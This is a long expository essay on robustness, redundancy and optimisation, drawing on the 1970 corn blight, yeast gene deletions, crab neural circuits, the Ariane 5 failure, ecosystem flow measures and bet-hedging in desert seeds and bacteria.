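A gene in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, caused the sterility. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes how this gene formed when parts of two other genes joined. Its protein, URF13, sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondria and makes the plant both male-sterile and sensitive to a fungal toxin. When certain molecules bind to URF13, it opens pores in the membrane and the cell dies, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* (2026).

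For years the toxin sensitivity did little harm, because the usual strain of the southern corn leaf blight fungus, Race O, does not make the toxin that the new strain, Race T, produces. In *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) found the toxin genes in the same arrangement in Race T strains from places far apart, which suggests that the race arose only once.

Pataky (2020) said in a keynote talk that the average corn yield in 1970 was 16% lower than the year before. *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with its expected yield, and finds heavy losses in the south-east and the southern Corn Belt but normal or good yields farther north and west.

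Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in a 1984 Minnesota Public Radio interview (*Crop seeds, part 1*) that the breeders had not known the cytoplasm carried this susceptibility. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) also argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology and not a blunder.

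There had been warnings before the epidemic, though. Bruns dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. Two plant pathologists in Wisconsin also noticed that plants with the Texas cytoplasm suffered badly from a different disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn*, 2025). It seems that nobody foresaw an epidemic on this scale, but the warnings were a reason not to put the same cytoplasm in almost every field.

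The epidemic lasted one season. Seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm, and Pataky reports that two years later the average yield was 10% higher than ever before. The crop was not robust to Race T, but the industry could adapt because breeders still had lines with normal cytoplasm, whereas *Buchnera* has no comparable reserve of the genes it has lost.

The national loss depended more on how many plants were susceptible than on how much yield each one lost. If the other plants yielded normally, a 16% loss overall means that plants with the Texas cytoplasm lost 18% or 19% on average. If only a tenth of the crop had carried that cytoplasm and the disease had been just as severe in those plants, the national loss would have been less than 2%. It might have been even smaller, because resistant plants can slow the spread of a fungus, much as empty sites slowed the spread of fire in Carlson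 and Doyle's forest.

Uniformity is therefore a different weakness from specialisation. A mutator that can use only glucose is vulnerable whatever its neighbours are like, but a population of varied specialists may still be able to use many foods. Mixing varieties of corn leaves each plant as vulnerable as before, but makes the plants less likely to all fail together.

Suppose two crop varieties are each vulnerable to a different disease that halves the variety's yield. Each disease strikes in one year out of ten, independently of the other. A farmer who plants only one variety loses half the crop in 10% of years. A farmer who plants equal areas of both loses a quarter of the crop in 18% of years and half of it in 1%. The average loss is 5% either way, so a comparison of average yields would show no advantage in planting both.

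## What does redundancy do for an organism?

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and a cell can lose any one of about 5,000 of them and still live. A group of laboratories discovered this more than twenty years ago by deleting the genes one at a time. Yeung, Sahin and Andrews (2022), in *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, count only about 1,000 genes as essential, meaning that a cell with one set of chromosomes dies without them. Redundancy explains why some of the other genes are dispensable, because a second copy of a gene can take over when the first fails. Many of the rest seem to do jobs that the cell didn't need in the laboratory.

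### Deleting genes one at a time

Survival is a low standard, so researchers also measure how fast the deletion strains grow. About 80% have a fitness within 5% of normal. But if a strain leaves 4% fewer descendants per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs halve in 17 generations. A deletion with little visible effect on a laboratory plate could therefore be disastrous when the strain has to compete.

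Researchers have also deleted or weakened about 18 million pairs of genes. For about 550,000 of these pairs, the cells grew worse than expected from the effects of each mutation alone. Yeung and colleagues take this as clear evidence that genes buffer one another. The two genes in a pair may still do different jobs, since a cell with a fault in one process may cope badly with a fault in another.

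Whether a gene is essential also depends on the rest of the genome. Van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (*Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, 2020) kept yeast alive with heat-sensitive versions of essential genes. They warmed 100 to 150 million cells of each strain to disable those genes, and looked for mutants that could live without the gene altogether. They found such mutants for 124 of the 728 genes tested (17%). For example, cells could survive without the gene NTF2 if they had an extra copy of another gene, GSP1. This is adaptation rather than redundancy, because the ordinary cell had no working backup and only rare mutants acquired one.

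Duplicated genes give a more direct test of redundancy. *All duplicates are not equal* (Hakes, Pinney and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 8% of yeast's duplicated genes are essential, compared with about 29% of genes without a duplicate. Suppose that 29% of the duplicated genes would have been essential without their copies. Then, for 21 of every 100 duplicated genes, the cell can survive losing the gene only because it has a copy. For another 8, it cannot survive the loss even with the copy, and for the remaining 71, it could survive without one.

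Even 21 may be too high, because evolution does not keep duplicates at random. Hakes and colleagues note that genes for responding to the environment are among those that tend to persist in two copies. A cell in favourable laboratory conditions may not need such genes at all, whether or not they have a backup.

### Why most deletions seem to do nothing

Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017), in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*, tried to measure how much redundancy contributes to the lack of response when a gene is deleted. They used records of gene activity in 1,484 deletion strains, which can reveal effects that growth rates miss. In 784 of them, the deletion had almost no effect, which they defined as at most three genes changing significantly in activity by more than 1.7-fold.

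The first step was to look for duplicate genes. A gene counted as redundant if it had a close duplicate and deleting either one had almost no effect. Each deletion strain also had to grow no worse than normal in at least 95% of 278 other conditions, because a complete backup should work in all of them. Of the 784 genes, 133 (17%) met these criteria.

Next they looked for parallel pathways, which are different routes to the same result. They started with pairs of unrelated genes whose combined loss did more harm than expected, but estimated that about 70% of these pairs would be false positives. So they also required each pair to have no more than 40 harmful combinations with other genes, since a gene with a perfect backup should matter only when the backup is missing too. This reduced the estimated false positives to 8% and left 97 genes, or 12%.

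Amini and colleagues attributed the remaining 554 genes, 71% of the total, to conditions in which the cell needs them. They got this figure by subtraction and did not have to find such a condition for each gene. The 554 also include some real backups that did not meet their strict criteria. They could recognise a pair of duplicates only if both genes were among the 1,484, which was true of 205 of the 1,298 known pairs.

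Amini and colleagues also found that the deletions with almost no effect on gene activity harmed growth in fewer of the 278 conditions than other deletions did, which raises doubts about the 71% figure. The deleted genes may have specialised functions that none of those conditions required, but that is harder to test. However, the researchers doubt that all of their parallel pathways are true backups, which would make redundancy even rarer. They call the 29% total a rough estimate. Redundancy would explain most of the 784 cases only if they had missed more than 160 redundant genes, which is possible.

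The types of gene involved make their interpretation more plausible. Deleting genes for meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces yeast spores, often had no effect, and few of these genes had backups. A yeast cell multiplying in rich broth does not need meiosis, but its descendants may need spores when food runs out. Duplicates did much more to protect cells from the loss of genes for protein kinases, which switch other proteins on and off.

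Much of what looks like spare capacity in one environment is probably useful in another, as *E. coli* strains with artificially reduced genomes also suggest.

### Parts that overlap without being identical

Amini and colleagues excluded pairs of genes that can replace each other in one condition but not in another. Biologists call this partial overlap in function between different parts degeneracy, a term that Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally applied to examples throughout biology in a 2001 review. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats to illustrate how degeneracy differs from redundancy. A boat with two identical engines has redundancy, but bad fuel can stop both engines. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, so it can still be rowed when there is no wind.

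Cells can process glucose through either glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway (Whitacre 2010, *Degeneracy*). Each can substitute for the other if necessary, although their effects on the cell are not identical. Whitacre also repeats Edelman and Gally's observation that planners usually avoid such overlaps. Planners give each part one job, which makes the system easier to understand, and add identical spares for safety.

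Degeneracy can also protect a system through chains of substitutions, which Whitacre and Bender (*Networked buffering*, 2010) call networked buffering. For example, two teams of four workers might each have to cover jobs A, B, C and D, with every worker knowing two of the jobs. In the redundant team, two workers know A and B, and the other two know C and D. In the degenerate team, one worker knows A and B, another knows B and C, a third knows C and D, and the fourth knows D and A. Both teams have exactly two people who can do each job.

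| Jobs needed at once | Redundant team | Degenerate team |
|---|---|---|
| One each of A, B, C and D | Can do it | Can do it |
| Two A, one B, one D | Cannot | Can do it |
| Two A, two D | Can do it | Cannot |

In the second row, the demand for C has disappeared and the demand for A has doubled. Nobody in the degenerate team knows both A and C, but the worker who was doing C can switch to D, which frees the worker who was doing D to switch to A. The redundant team also has a spare person, but that person knows only C and D. Of the 35 possible combinations of four jobs, the degenerate team can handle 15 and the redundant team 9. The degenerate team doesn't always do better, as the third row shows.

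Whitacre and Bender simulated cells whose proteins can each do two jobs. Cells with degenerate proteins, whose jobs only partly overlap, survived more mutations than cells with redundant proteins, which do the same jobs. This advantage disappeared when only proteins that shared a job with the missing one could respond. About half of the degenerate cells' robustness therefore came from chains of substitution, in which one protein takes over the missing protein's job and another takes over the job that protein left.

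They conclude that robustness need not involve a simple trade-off with efficiency, although discussions of highly optimised tolerance have suggested that it does. Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, similarly found that degeneracy made simulated fleets of vehicles much more robust to changes that the planners had not predicted, without making the fleets less efficient.

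These results are evidence against the strong claim that optimisation always reduces robustness. However, proteins in the simulated cells could combine almost any two functions without doing either one worse, which may not be true of real proteins. If a protein that does two jobs does both less well than specialised proteins would, degeneracy reduces performance even when it requires no extra parts.

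### One rhythm from many settings

Crabs are a well-studied example of different components producing the same behaviour. A small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls a crab's stomach. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* describes how three pacemaker neurons drive the rhythm by repeatedly inhibiting the other two groups.

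How a neuron fires depends on its ion channels, which let electric current flow in and out, and on its connections with other neurons. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed with computer models that circuits with very different channels and connections could produce almost the same pyloric rhythm. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings from real animals confirmed this. A more recent modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found a set of circuits whose neurons fired in the same order even though seven of the circuits' 15 adjustable parameters varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

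Warming can reveal differences between these circuits that don't show up in the rhythm at a single temperature, because some channels respond to heat more strongly than others. Suppose that in cool water a neuron in crab 1 has an inward current of 3 and an outward current of 2, while the same neuron in crab 2 has 9 and 8. The net inward current is 1 in both. If warming multiplies the inward current by 1.5 and the outward current by 2, the net inward current falls to 0.5 in crab 1 and to −2.5 in crab 2.

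Real circuits have many more currents, and some combinations keep the rhythm going across a range of temperatures. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* examines models with such combinations and finds that removing the same current can have different effects in cool and warm conditions. Acidity also reveals hidden differences between animals. Experiments on crab neurons show that the pyloric rhythm withstands large changes in acidity, but the limit varies from one animal to another.

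Model circuits tolerate changes in the connections between neurons better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels, according to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

Each crab has only one combination of channels at a time, so this variety doesn't give it a spare circuit. Any benefit goes to the population, as with mixed plantings of corn.

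### Two identical units on Ariane 5

Identical backups can fail together. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency (ESA) launched on 4 June 1996, had two identical inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and motion, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both failed at the same time, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

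The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to errors in the specification and design of its software. Both of the rocket's inertial reference units had to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Engineers had designed the system for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, and on Ariane 5 the number was too large. Each unit handled the error as a fault in its own hardware and shut down. The journalist Furniss reported in *Flight International* that nobody had tested the system for Ariane 5's launch conditions.

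Shutting down would have been sensible if a component had broken in one unit, because the other would probably still have worked. Copies guard against independent faults, but not against a mistaken assumption that they all share. Suppose that each unit has an independent one in 1,000 chance of a component fault on each flight, so that both fail in one flight in a million. A one in 10,000 chance of a software error that affects both would raise this to about 101 flights in a million, and adding a third identical unit would reduce it only to about 100.

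The faulty calculation was part of a procedure for aligning the units before launch, which had no purpose once Ariane 5 left the ground. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore advises engineers to run only the software the rocket needs in flight, and not to let any sensor stop sending its best available data. A second unit with a different design might have survived, but only if its designers had not made the same assumption about the rocket's speed.

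An identical copy of a gene gives good protection against mutation, because a mutation usually damages one copy and leaves the other intact. But if a toxin blocks the protein that both copies encode, the cell loses the function of both at once. The two genes must differ for one gene's protein to keep working despite the toxin, and this difference may also prevent the genes from fully replacing each other.

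### Why selection keeps a backup

A backup that does nothing else is hard for evolution to preserve. Suppose mutation disables a gene in one cell per million in each generation. A perfect backup saves that one cell, so it raises average fitness by about one part in a million. But mutation also disables the backup at about the same rate, so selection can barely preserve it even if making the spare protein doesn't reduce the cell's fitness. If making it reduces fitness by more than one part in a million, cells that lose the backup do better.

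Most lasting backups therefore probably have another use. Degenerate parts are one example. Selection keeps each part for the job only it can do, so the protection they give each other is a side effect. Whitacre and Bender think organisms acquired much of their degeneracy passively in this way.

A cell may also need two copies of a gene to make enough protein. Proteins that form a complex often have to be present in the right proportions. An ancestor of baker's yeast once duplicated its entire genome, which doubled every protein in a complex at once and kept the proportions the same. Losing one of the extra genes afterwards would upset this balance, which might not kill the cell but might harm it enough for selection to preserve the gene.

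Hakes and colleagues suggest this to explain a difference between two kinds of duplicate. About 6% of the genes that survive in pairs from the whole-genome duplication are essential, compared with about 9% of those from smaller duplications. For genes whose proteins belong to complexes, the figures are 10% and 21%. The pairs from the whole-genome duplication also have more similar functions, as we would expect if selection had kept them for their quantity rather than for new functions. If this is right, the cell is robust to losing these genes because it benefits from having both copies all the time.

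Some equipment also takes fewer resources to keep ready than it first appears. Amini and colleagues describe a group of seven proteins, the GID complex, that helps yeast stop making its own sugar when glucose becomes available. One of them, Vid24, is undetectable while the cell is making sugar and accumulates rapidly when glucose arrives. The cell can therefore switch the whole complex on and off by controlling one part. About 14% of the protein complexes they examined had a part whose production varied this strongly.

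### The paradox of robustness

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank calls the decline of well-protected parts the paradox of robustness. This decline can also make a backup essential. In 2007 he modelled this in a receptor, a protein that should send a signal when it binds the right molecule but sometimes binds the wrong one.

The receptor has two defences. It can hold wrong molecules less tightly, so that they fall off 1 + δ times as fast as the right one, or it can wait for a time τ before sending a signal. The delay acts as a buffer, since most wrong molecules will have fallen off before it ends. However, it also loses some correct signals, and a more discriminating receptor costs more to make. Frank combines these effects in one formula for fitness:

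w = e^(−cδ) · e^(−τ) · (1 − b·e^(−(1+δ)τ)),

where c is the cost of discrimination and b is the amount of harm that wrong molecules could do. The table gives the best designs when c is 0.1, calculated from this formula.

| Situation | Discrimination, δ | Delay, τ | Fitness, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interference (b = 1) | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| More interference (b = 10), only the receptor evolves | 8.8 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
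| More interference (b = 10), both evolve | 5.6 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| The same organism after losing the extra delay | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

When interference increases, an organism that can evolve a longer delay becomes fitter than one that cannot, although its receptor is less discriminating. But if it later loses the extra delay, its fitness falls to half that of an organism that never had it. This buffer is then almost impossible to remove, even though the organism originally did without it.

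Harmful mutations can add to the decline, but Frank expects selection for cheaper parts to matter more, because mutation is usually a weak force.

*Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) extends the argument to cancer. Our cells have several defences against it, including limits on cell division and a system that makes damaged cells kill themselves. If evolution added another defence, a fault in an old one would do less harm, so the old ones could slowly deteriorate. The new defence would then be needed to keep cancer as rare as it was before.

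No biologist has traced this sequence in a real species. Frank says that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because a researcher would have to identify when a new defence appeared and then follow the decline of the older ones. The best example he found is from computing. Companies used to buy expensive, reliable disks because losing one meant losing its data. They now often spread partly duplicated data across an array of disks, so the system can rebuild the contents of any disk that fails. Since one failure matters much less, they can buy cheaper disks that fail more often.

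The disks support the argument about costs better than the argument about evolution, because engineers chose them deliberately and could go back to reliable ones. They also show that robustness and efficiency can improve together. Extra disks cost money, but their protection can save more by making expensive disks unnecessary.

According to a related theory, constructive neutral evolution, a cell can come to depend on a protective mechanism without using its resources any more efficiently. The protein Hsp90, for example, helps other proteins fold into the right shape, so some mutations that would otherwise spoil them become harmless. Such mutations can spread by chance until the cell can no longer do without Hsp90.

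Frank proposed testing his theory by letting microbes evolve in the laboratory. Researchers would choose a trait that takes resources to maintain, such as the ability to repair damage, and give some populations an extra buffer that made the trait less important. If he is right, the trait should decline faster in those populations than in the others, and removing the buffer afterwards should leave them worse off than populations that never had it.

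## Are organisms optimised at all?

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection optimises organisms, partly because they have different measures in mind. The plant biologist Hamant, who comes close to claiming that optimisation always reduces robustness, says that evolution doesn't optimise organisms and that plants are robust because they are inefficient. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, argue that many living systems perform almost as well as physics allows. Both can be right about the same organism; for example, a plant that wastes much of its seed in most years may still have the highest long-run growth its environment allows.

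### Hamant's case

Hamant traces the idea of biological optimisation partly to a biased reading of Darwin, who introduced natural selection by comparing it with the work of breeders. Breeders have a goal, such as a higher yield, but natural selection has none. He also criticises engineers who copy the hooks of burdock seeds or the water-repellent surface of lotus leaves as if evolution had perfected them. Burdock and lotus, like all plants, convert less than 2% of the solar energy that reaches them through photosynthesis.

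Hamant also lists features of plants that look like poor engineering. Many processes in their cells are random, and many genes belong to families with overlapping functions. Organs reach a reproducible shape even though the layout of their tissues varies. Plants spend energy to maintain a voltage across their cell membranes, and some rhythms depend on delays that the cell actively maintains. Plants also have "incoherent" circuits, in which one signal switches a gene on by one route and off by another. He thinks these features keep plants adaptable.

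In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he says that "evolution selects the most robust", and that this is true by definition, because a species that lasts for millions of years must survive many fluctuations. He contrasts sharks, which he considers robust and inefficient, with orchids that depend on a single insect, which he says will probably disappear. But if robustness is defined as long survival, no surviving species could count against the claim. If it is defined independently of survival, there are counterexamples, such as the bacterium *Buchnera*, which has lost most of its genes and cannot live outside aphids, yet has lasted for more than 100 million years.

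The interviewer, Nate Hagens, suggested that evolution might be a long series of periods in which selection favoured whatever was most efficient at the time. Hamant replied that the lineages that last for tens or hundreds of millions of years are robust. But the robustness of surviving lineages doesn't show what selection favoured in each generation. In the evolving forests of Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, selection favoured the fragile "hares" in most generations, although only the "tortoises" could survive indefinitely. Hamant concedes that high performance gives good fitness when resources are abundant.

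### What a yield of 2% measures

Plants that capture little light may still be optimised for fitness, which is roughly how many descendants they leave. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* treats fitness as a function that rises with performance at each of several tasks, and usually no single design is best at all of them. Snails, for example, trade growth against shell strength.

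Suppose one plant captures 4% of the light and would produce 200 seeds, but survives to do so only 40% of the time. Another captures 2% and would produce 100 seeds, but survives 95% of the time. On average, the first produces 80 seeds and the second 95. Selection would favour the second plant, which is less efficient but better optimised for fitness. Hamant himself writes that evolution selects for fitness. If so, selection is a form of optimisation in the sense used here, even though it has no goal and may never reach the best design.

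The paper Hamant cites for the 2% figure argues for optimisation. *Quieting a noisy antenna reproduces photosynthetic light harvesting spectra* (Arp, Kistner-Morris and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that photosynthesis has a quantum efficiency near 100%, meaning that almost every packet of light the pigments absorb drives the chemistry. The yield can still be below 2% because it also accounts for light the plant never absorbs and energy lost in later steps.

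Arp and colleagues wanted to explain why plants absorb red and blue light but reflect much of the green, where sunlight is strong. Their model has two pigments that absorb light of slightly different colours and feed one output, which needs energy at a fixed rate. Too much energy drives harmful reactions, and too little leaves the output short. If both pigments absorb almost the same colour, the supply rises and falls with the sunlight. If their colours are far apart, one pigment usually supplies much too much energy and the other much too little. The steadiest supply comes from two similar colours that differ as much as possible in brightness, and these lie where the solar spectrum is steepest. Green light is at the top of the spectrum, where the slope is shallow.

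The model predicts ten absorption peaks in plants and two kinds of bacteria with an average error of 2.1%, but this figure makes it seem more precise than it is. The largest errors are about 5%, which for one plant pigment means a predicted wavelength of 620 nanometres instead of 652, a difference of about a tenth of the visible range. In this model, a steadier supply also gives a higher power output, so robustness and efficiency improve together. Hamant draws nearly the opposite lesson from the colour of plants. He told the podcast Taproot (2022) that plants build their abilities on fluctuation, not on performance or efficiency.

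*Photosynthesis Under a Red Sun* (2023) explains the red absorption band with a different optimum. Absorbing bluer light requires the plant to make more pigment, while redder light is harder to capture because heat has already excited some of the pigment molecules. The model reproduces the red bands of plants and purple bacteria if about 96% of the captured energy goes into building and repairing the light-harvesting equipment, but the researchers chose that percentage because it produced this match. Two models that optimise different quantities can therefore fit the same colour, so a good fit is only weak evidence that selection optimised either quantity.

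The untidy features Hamant lists, such as random processes and incoherent circuits, are also ambiguous evidence. If they protect a plant, selection may have favoured them for that reason, which would make them part of a well-optimised design. If they don't, they may show that the plant is poorly optimised, but they don't explain why it is robust.

### Is there a best balance between efficiency and reserve?

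Hamant's general claim that high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency rests partly on a study of ecosystems by Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009). *Quantifying sustainability* describes an ecosystem as a network of flows, such as carbon passing from prey to predators. It summarises the network by its ascendency, A, which measures how far the flows keep to a few definite routes, and its reserve, Φ, which measures the scope for using other routes.

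In the cypress swamps of southern Florida, carbon passes from prawns to alligators through large fish, turtles or snakes. The route through fish is the most efficient. If it replaced the other two, the total flow would rise from 102.6 to 121.8 milligrams of carbon per square metre per year, but the reserve would fall from 121.3 to zero. A virus that killed the fish would then cut the alligators off from the prawns. With all three routes, turtles and snakes might make up for the loss of the fish, and the total flow would fall only from 102.6 to 99.7.

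Ulanowicz and colleagues combine the two quantities in a measure of robustness. Let a be ascendency's share of the total, A/(A + Φ). Then

robustness = total flow × F, where F = −e · a^b · ln(a^b).

F is zero if the network is all ascendency or all reserve, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when a = e^(−1/b). A larger b moves the peak towards more streamlined networks.

The curve has a peak because Ulanowicz and colleagues chose a formula that has one. They reasoned that an ecosystem with almost no organisation or almost no reserve would soon perish, which is plausible but does not show where the best balance lies. They say that the available data were not enough to determine b, so they plotted real ecosystems on a graph of the average number of links per species or group against the effective number of steps in the food chain. The ecosystems fell inside a rectangle spanning 1 to about 3 links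 and 2 to 4.5 steps, with no visible pattern within it. Ulanowicz and colleagues assumed that the centre was safest because it was farthest from the edges. This puts the peak at a = 0.46, with b = 1.288. (The paper gives the centre as 1.25 links, apparently a misprint, since the calculation works only with 2.) They chose the upper limit of 4.5 steps arbitrarily, and they expect the position of the peak to remain controversial.

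The position of the peak affects whether an ecosystem counts as too streamlined. A colleague told them that in a collection of randomly assembled networks, the stable ones approached a value of a close to 0.37, which corresponds to b = 1. Cone Spring, a much-studied small ecosystem, has a value of 0.418. It could safely become more streamlined if the peak is at 0.46, but it is already too streamlined if the peak is at 0.37.

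A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't specify a disturbance, so it's unclear what a network with a high score can withstand. In the swamp example, with b = 1.288, the three-route network has a robustness of 93, while the network that has lost its fish has a robustness of 98, despite having one route fewer and little more than half the reserve. With b = 1 the scores are 101 and 99, so the ranking reverses. Ulanowicz and colleagues used the swamp only to illustrate what reserve means and intended the formula for whole ecosystems, but it doesn't specify a disturbance there either.

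Even if we accept the curve, it only partly supports Hamant's claim, because to the left of the peak a more streamlined network is also more robust. Ascendency and reserve compete only because they are defined as the two parts of a total. When that total is fixed, one can rise only if the other falls, but an ecosystem that grows can increase both. There is better evidence for particular trade-offs, such as a theorem that limits how steady glycolysis can keep a cell's ATP, but that theorem covers one pathway and doesn't establish a general law.

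### Close to the limits of physics

Some organs and cells perform far better than you would expect from the 2% figure. Bauer and colleagues point out that people can count single photons on a dark night. Insects see almost as sharply as the diffraction of light through their small lenses allows. When bacteria swim towards food, the random arrival of molecules at their surface limits how precisely they can steer.

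A common objection is that the parts of healthy organisms vary a great deal. Cells of the same kind contain different numbers of each protein, and connections between neurons differ in strength, which seems to show that evolution hasn't tuned them. Bauer and colleagues answer that an optimum can be nearly flat in many directions. Near the best design,

performance ≈ best performance − ½(λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + …).

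Each u is the distance from the best design along one combination of parameters, such as more of one protein together with less of another. Each λ measures how sharply performance falls in that direction. The distances appear only as squares because the performance surface is level at its peak, so a small step away lowers performance very little. The λs come from the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how a surface curves.

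Suppose λ₁ is 100 and λ₂ is 0.01. A move of 0.1 in the first direction lowers performance by 0.5, and so does a move of 10 in the second. A population could therefore vary a hundred times as much in the second direction without performing any worse. In a model of the crab's stomach rhythm, Bauer and colleagues found that some combinations could vary 100,000 times as much as others.

Bauer and colleagues' simplest example is the human retina. Its light-sensitive cells are scattered rather irregularly, whereas the lenses of a fly's eye form a nearly perfect lattice. Evenly spaced cells should collect more information because they leave no gaps and don't crowd together. Bauer and colleagues calculated how much information 1,141 receptors would provide about images with the statistics of natural scenes, both on a regular lattice and at random positions. The lattice always provided only slightly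 more information, whether the receptors' signals were noisy or clear. A disordered retina can therefore be close to optimal, and different people can have different arrangements.

The same theory explains why flies are different. In a compound eye, the distance between receptors also sets the size of each lens, which strongly affects how much the image blurs. An irregular arrangement would give many lenses the wrong size. The theory therefore predicts order in the fly's eye but allows disorder in the other, so it does more than justify whatever biologists find.

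This weakens Hamant's argument from randomness and uneven tissues, because we would expect such variation near a flat optimum. But it doesn't show that the whole organism is optimal. Bauer and colleagues had to choose a measure of performance in each case. For the retina, they used information per receptor, which is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for fitness. For the crab, they used how closely a circuit matched the rhythm of a reference circuit. That calculation shows that many circuits can produce a given rhythm, but not that the rhythm is the best one for a crab.

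Tolerance of varied parameters also does not imply tolerance of a changed environment. The formula describes performance in one environment. In another, performance may peak at different parameter values, or parameter changes that used to make little difference may reduce it sharply. This is why crabs whose stomach rhythms look alike in cool water can respond differently to warming. Losing a part is also different from varying its settings. Bauer and colleagues note that the gene network that lays out a fly embryo tolerates variation in some directions, but if it loses a gene, adjusting the others cannot restore the same performance.

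### Seeds that wait

Hamant's view and the optimisers' view are most compatible in an unpredictable environment, where the optimal design may look wasteful. The ecologist Dan Cohen showed this for desert plants in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Many desert annuals, which live for a single season, produce some seeds that stay dormant in the soil for a year or more, even in good conditions. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and it is hedging in the sense used earlier.

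Suppose that three years in four are good, and that each seed that germinates in a good year produces four new seeds. In a bad year, every seedling dies before producing any. A dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving to the next year. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds changes by a factor of

4g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year, and 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one.

If every seed germinates, the average factor is 0.75 × 4 = 3, the highest possible. But the first bad year kills the whole population. After ten years, only about 6% of such populations would still exist. The average size across all populations, including the extinct ones, would be about 59,000 times the starting size, but only because the few survivors would each have grown to about a million times their starting size.

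The average is misleading because populations multiply from year to year. A factor of 4 followed by a factor of 0 leaves nothing, however good the average of the two looks. Over a long period, a population grows at the geometric mean of its yearly factors:

long-run growth = (0.9 + 3.1g)^0.75 × (0.9(1 − g))^0.25.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
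|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.60 |
| 68% | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.32 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 3.69 | 0.09 | 2.79 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

The population grows fastest in the long run when about 68% of the seeds germinate. At that rate, it triples in a good year instead of quadrupling. Dormancy reduces growth in most years but is optimal across all years. Someone who studied the plant only in good years would call the dormant seeds a waste, as Hamant says of the light that plants don't use.

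The peak is fairly flat. A plant whose seeds germinate 50% of the time grows only about 4% more slowly per year than one with the best germination rate. This resembles the flat optima in the retina, but selection can still act on a 4% difference over many years.

The optimal plant is robust to bad years at the frequency it has adapted to. If half of all years became bad, its population would shrink by about 7% a year, while the population of a plant that germinated only 35% of its seeds would grow by about 8% a year. The second plant would have done worse in the old climate. Keeping more seeds dormant would also increase the harm from a different kind of hazard, such as a disease that killed dormant seeds.

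Bet-hedging must also survive runs of good years. In each good year, a type whose seeds all germinate increases by a third relative to the optimal type. After three good years in a row, it has increased by a factor of 2.4 relative to the optimal type, and then a bad year eliminates it. Bet-hedging can therefore evolve only if bad years come often enough to eliminate such rivals before they replace all the hedgers.

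Field records support Cohen's theory. Venable (2007), in *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals*, used 22 years of observations of ten species in the Sonoran Desert. Species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year kept a larger share of their seeds dormant, as the theory predicts, though some other difference between the species could be responsible. Gremer and Venable (2014), in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants*, tested the theory more strictly by calculating the best germination rate for each of 12 species. Their predictions matched the observed rates well, but only when the model included competition between plants, which the calculation above leaves out. When many seedlings compete for the same water, each produces fewer seeds, so a seed gives up less by staying dormant.

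Some bacteria seem to hedge too. A few cells in a population, called persisters, survive an antibiotic without resistance genes, and their descendants are as vulnerable as the original population was. In *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch* (2004), Balaban and colleagues studied *E. coli* mutants that produce unusually many persisters. They watched individual cells before, during and after treatment with ampicillin, which kills growing cells. The survivors had been growing slowly or not at all before the drug arrived, so their slow growth was not a response to it. Like dormant seeds, they had missed a chance to grow and were protected as a result.

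This doesn't prove that selection favoured persisters as a hedge, because a few cells might stop growing by accident. An evolution experiment gives more direct evidence that selection can adjust how long bacteria wait before growing. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (2014), Fridman and colleagues repeatedly exposed *E. coli* to high doses of ampicillin for a fixed number of hours. The bacteria evolved to wait longer before growing in fresh food, and the wait came to match the length of the exposure. This made them robust to the treatment they met repeatedly, but a longer treatment would presumably have killed many of them as they started to grow.

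## Why do trained models fail when the data change?

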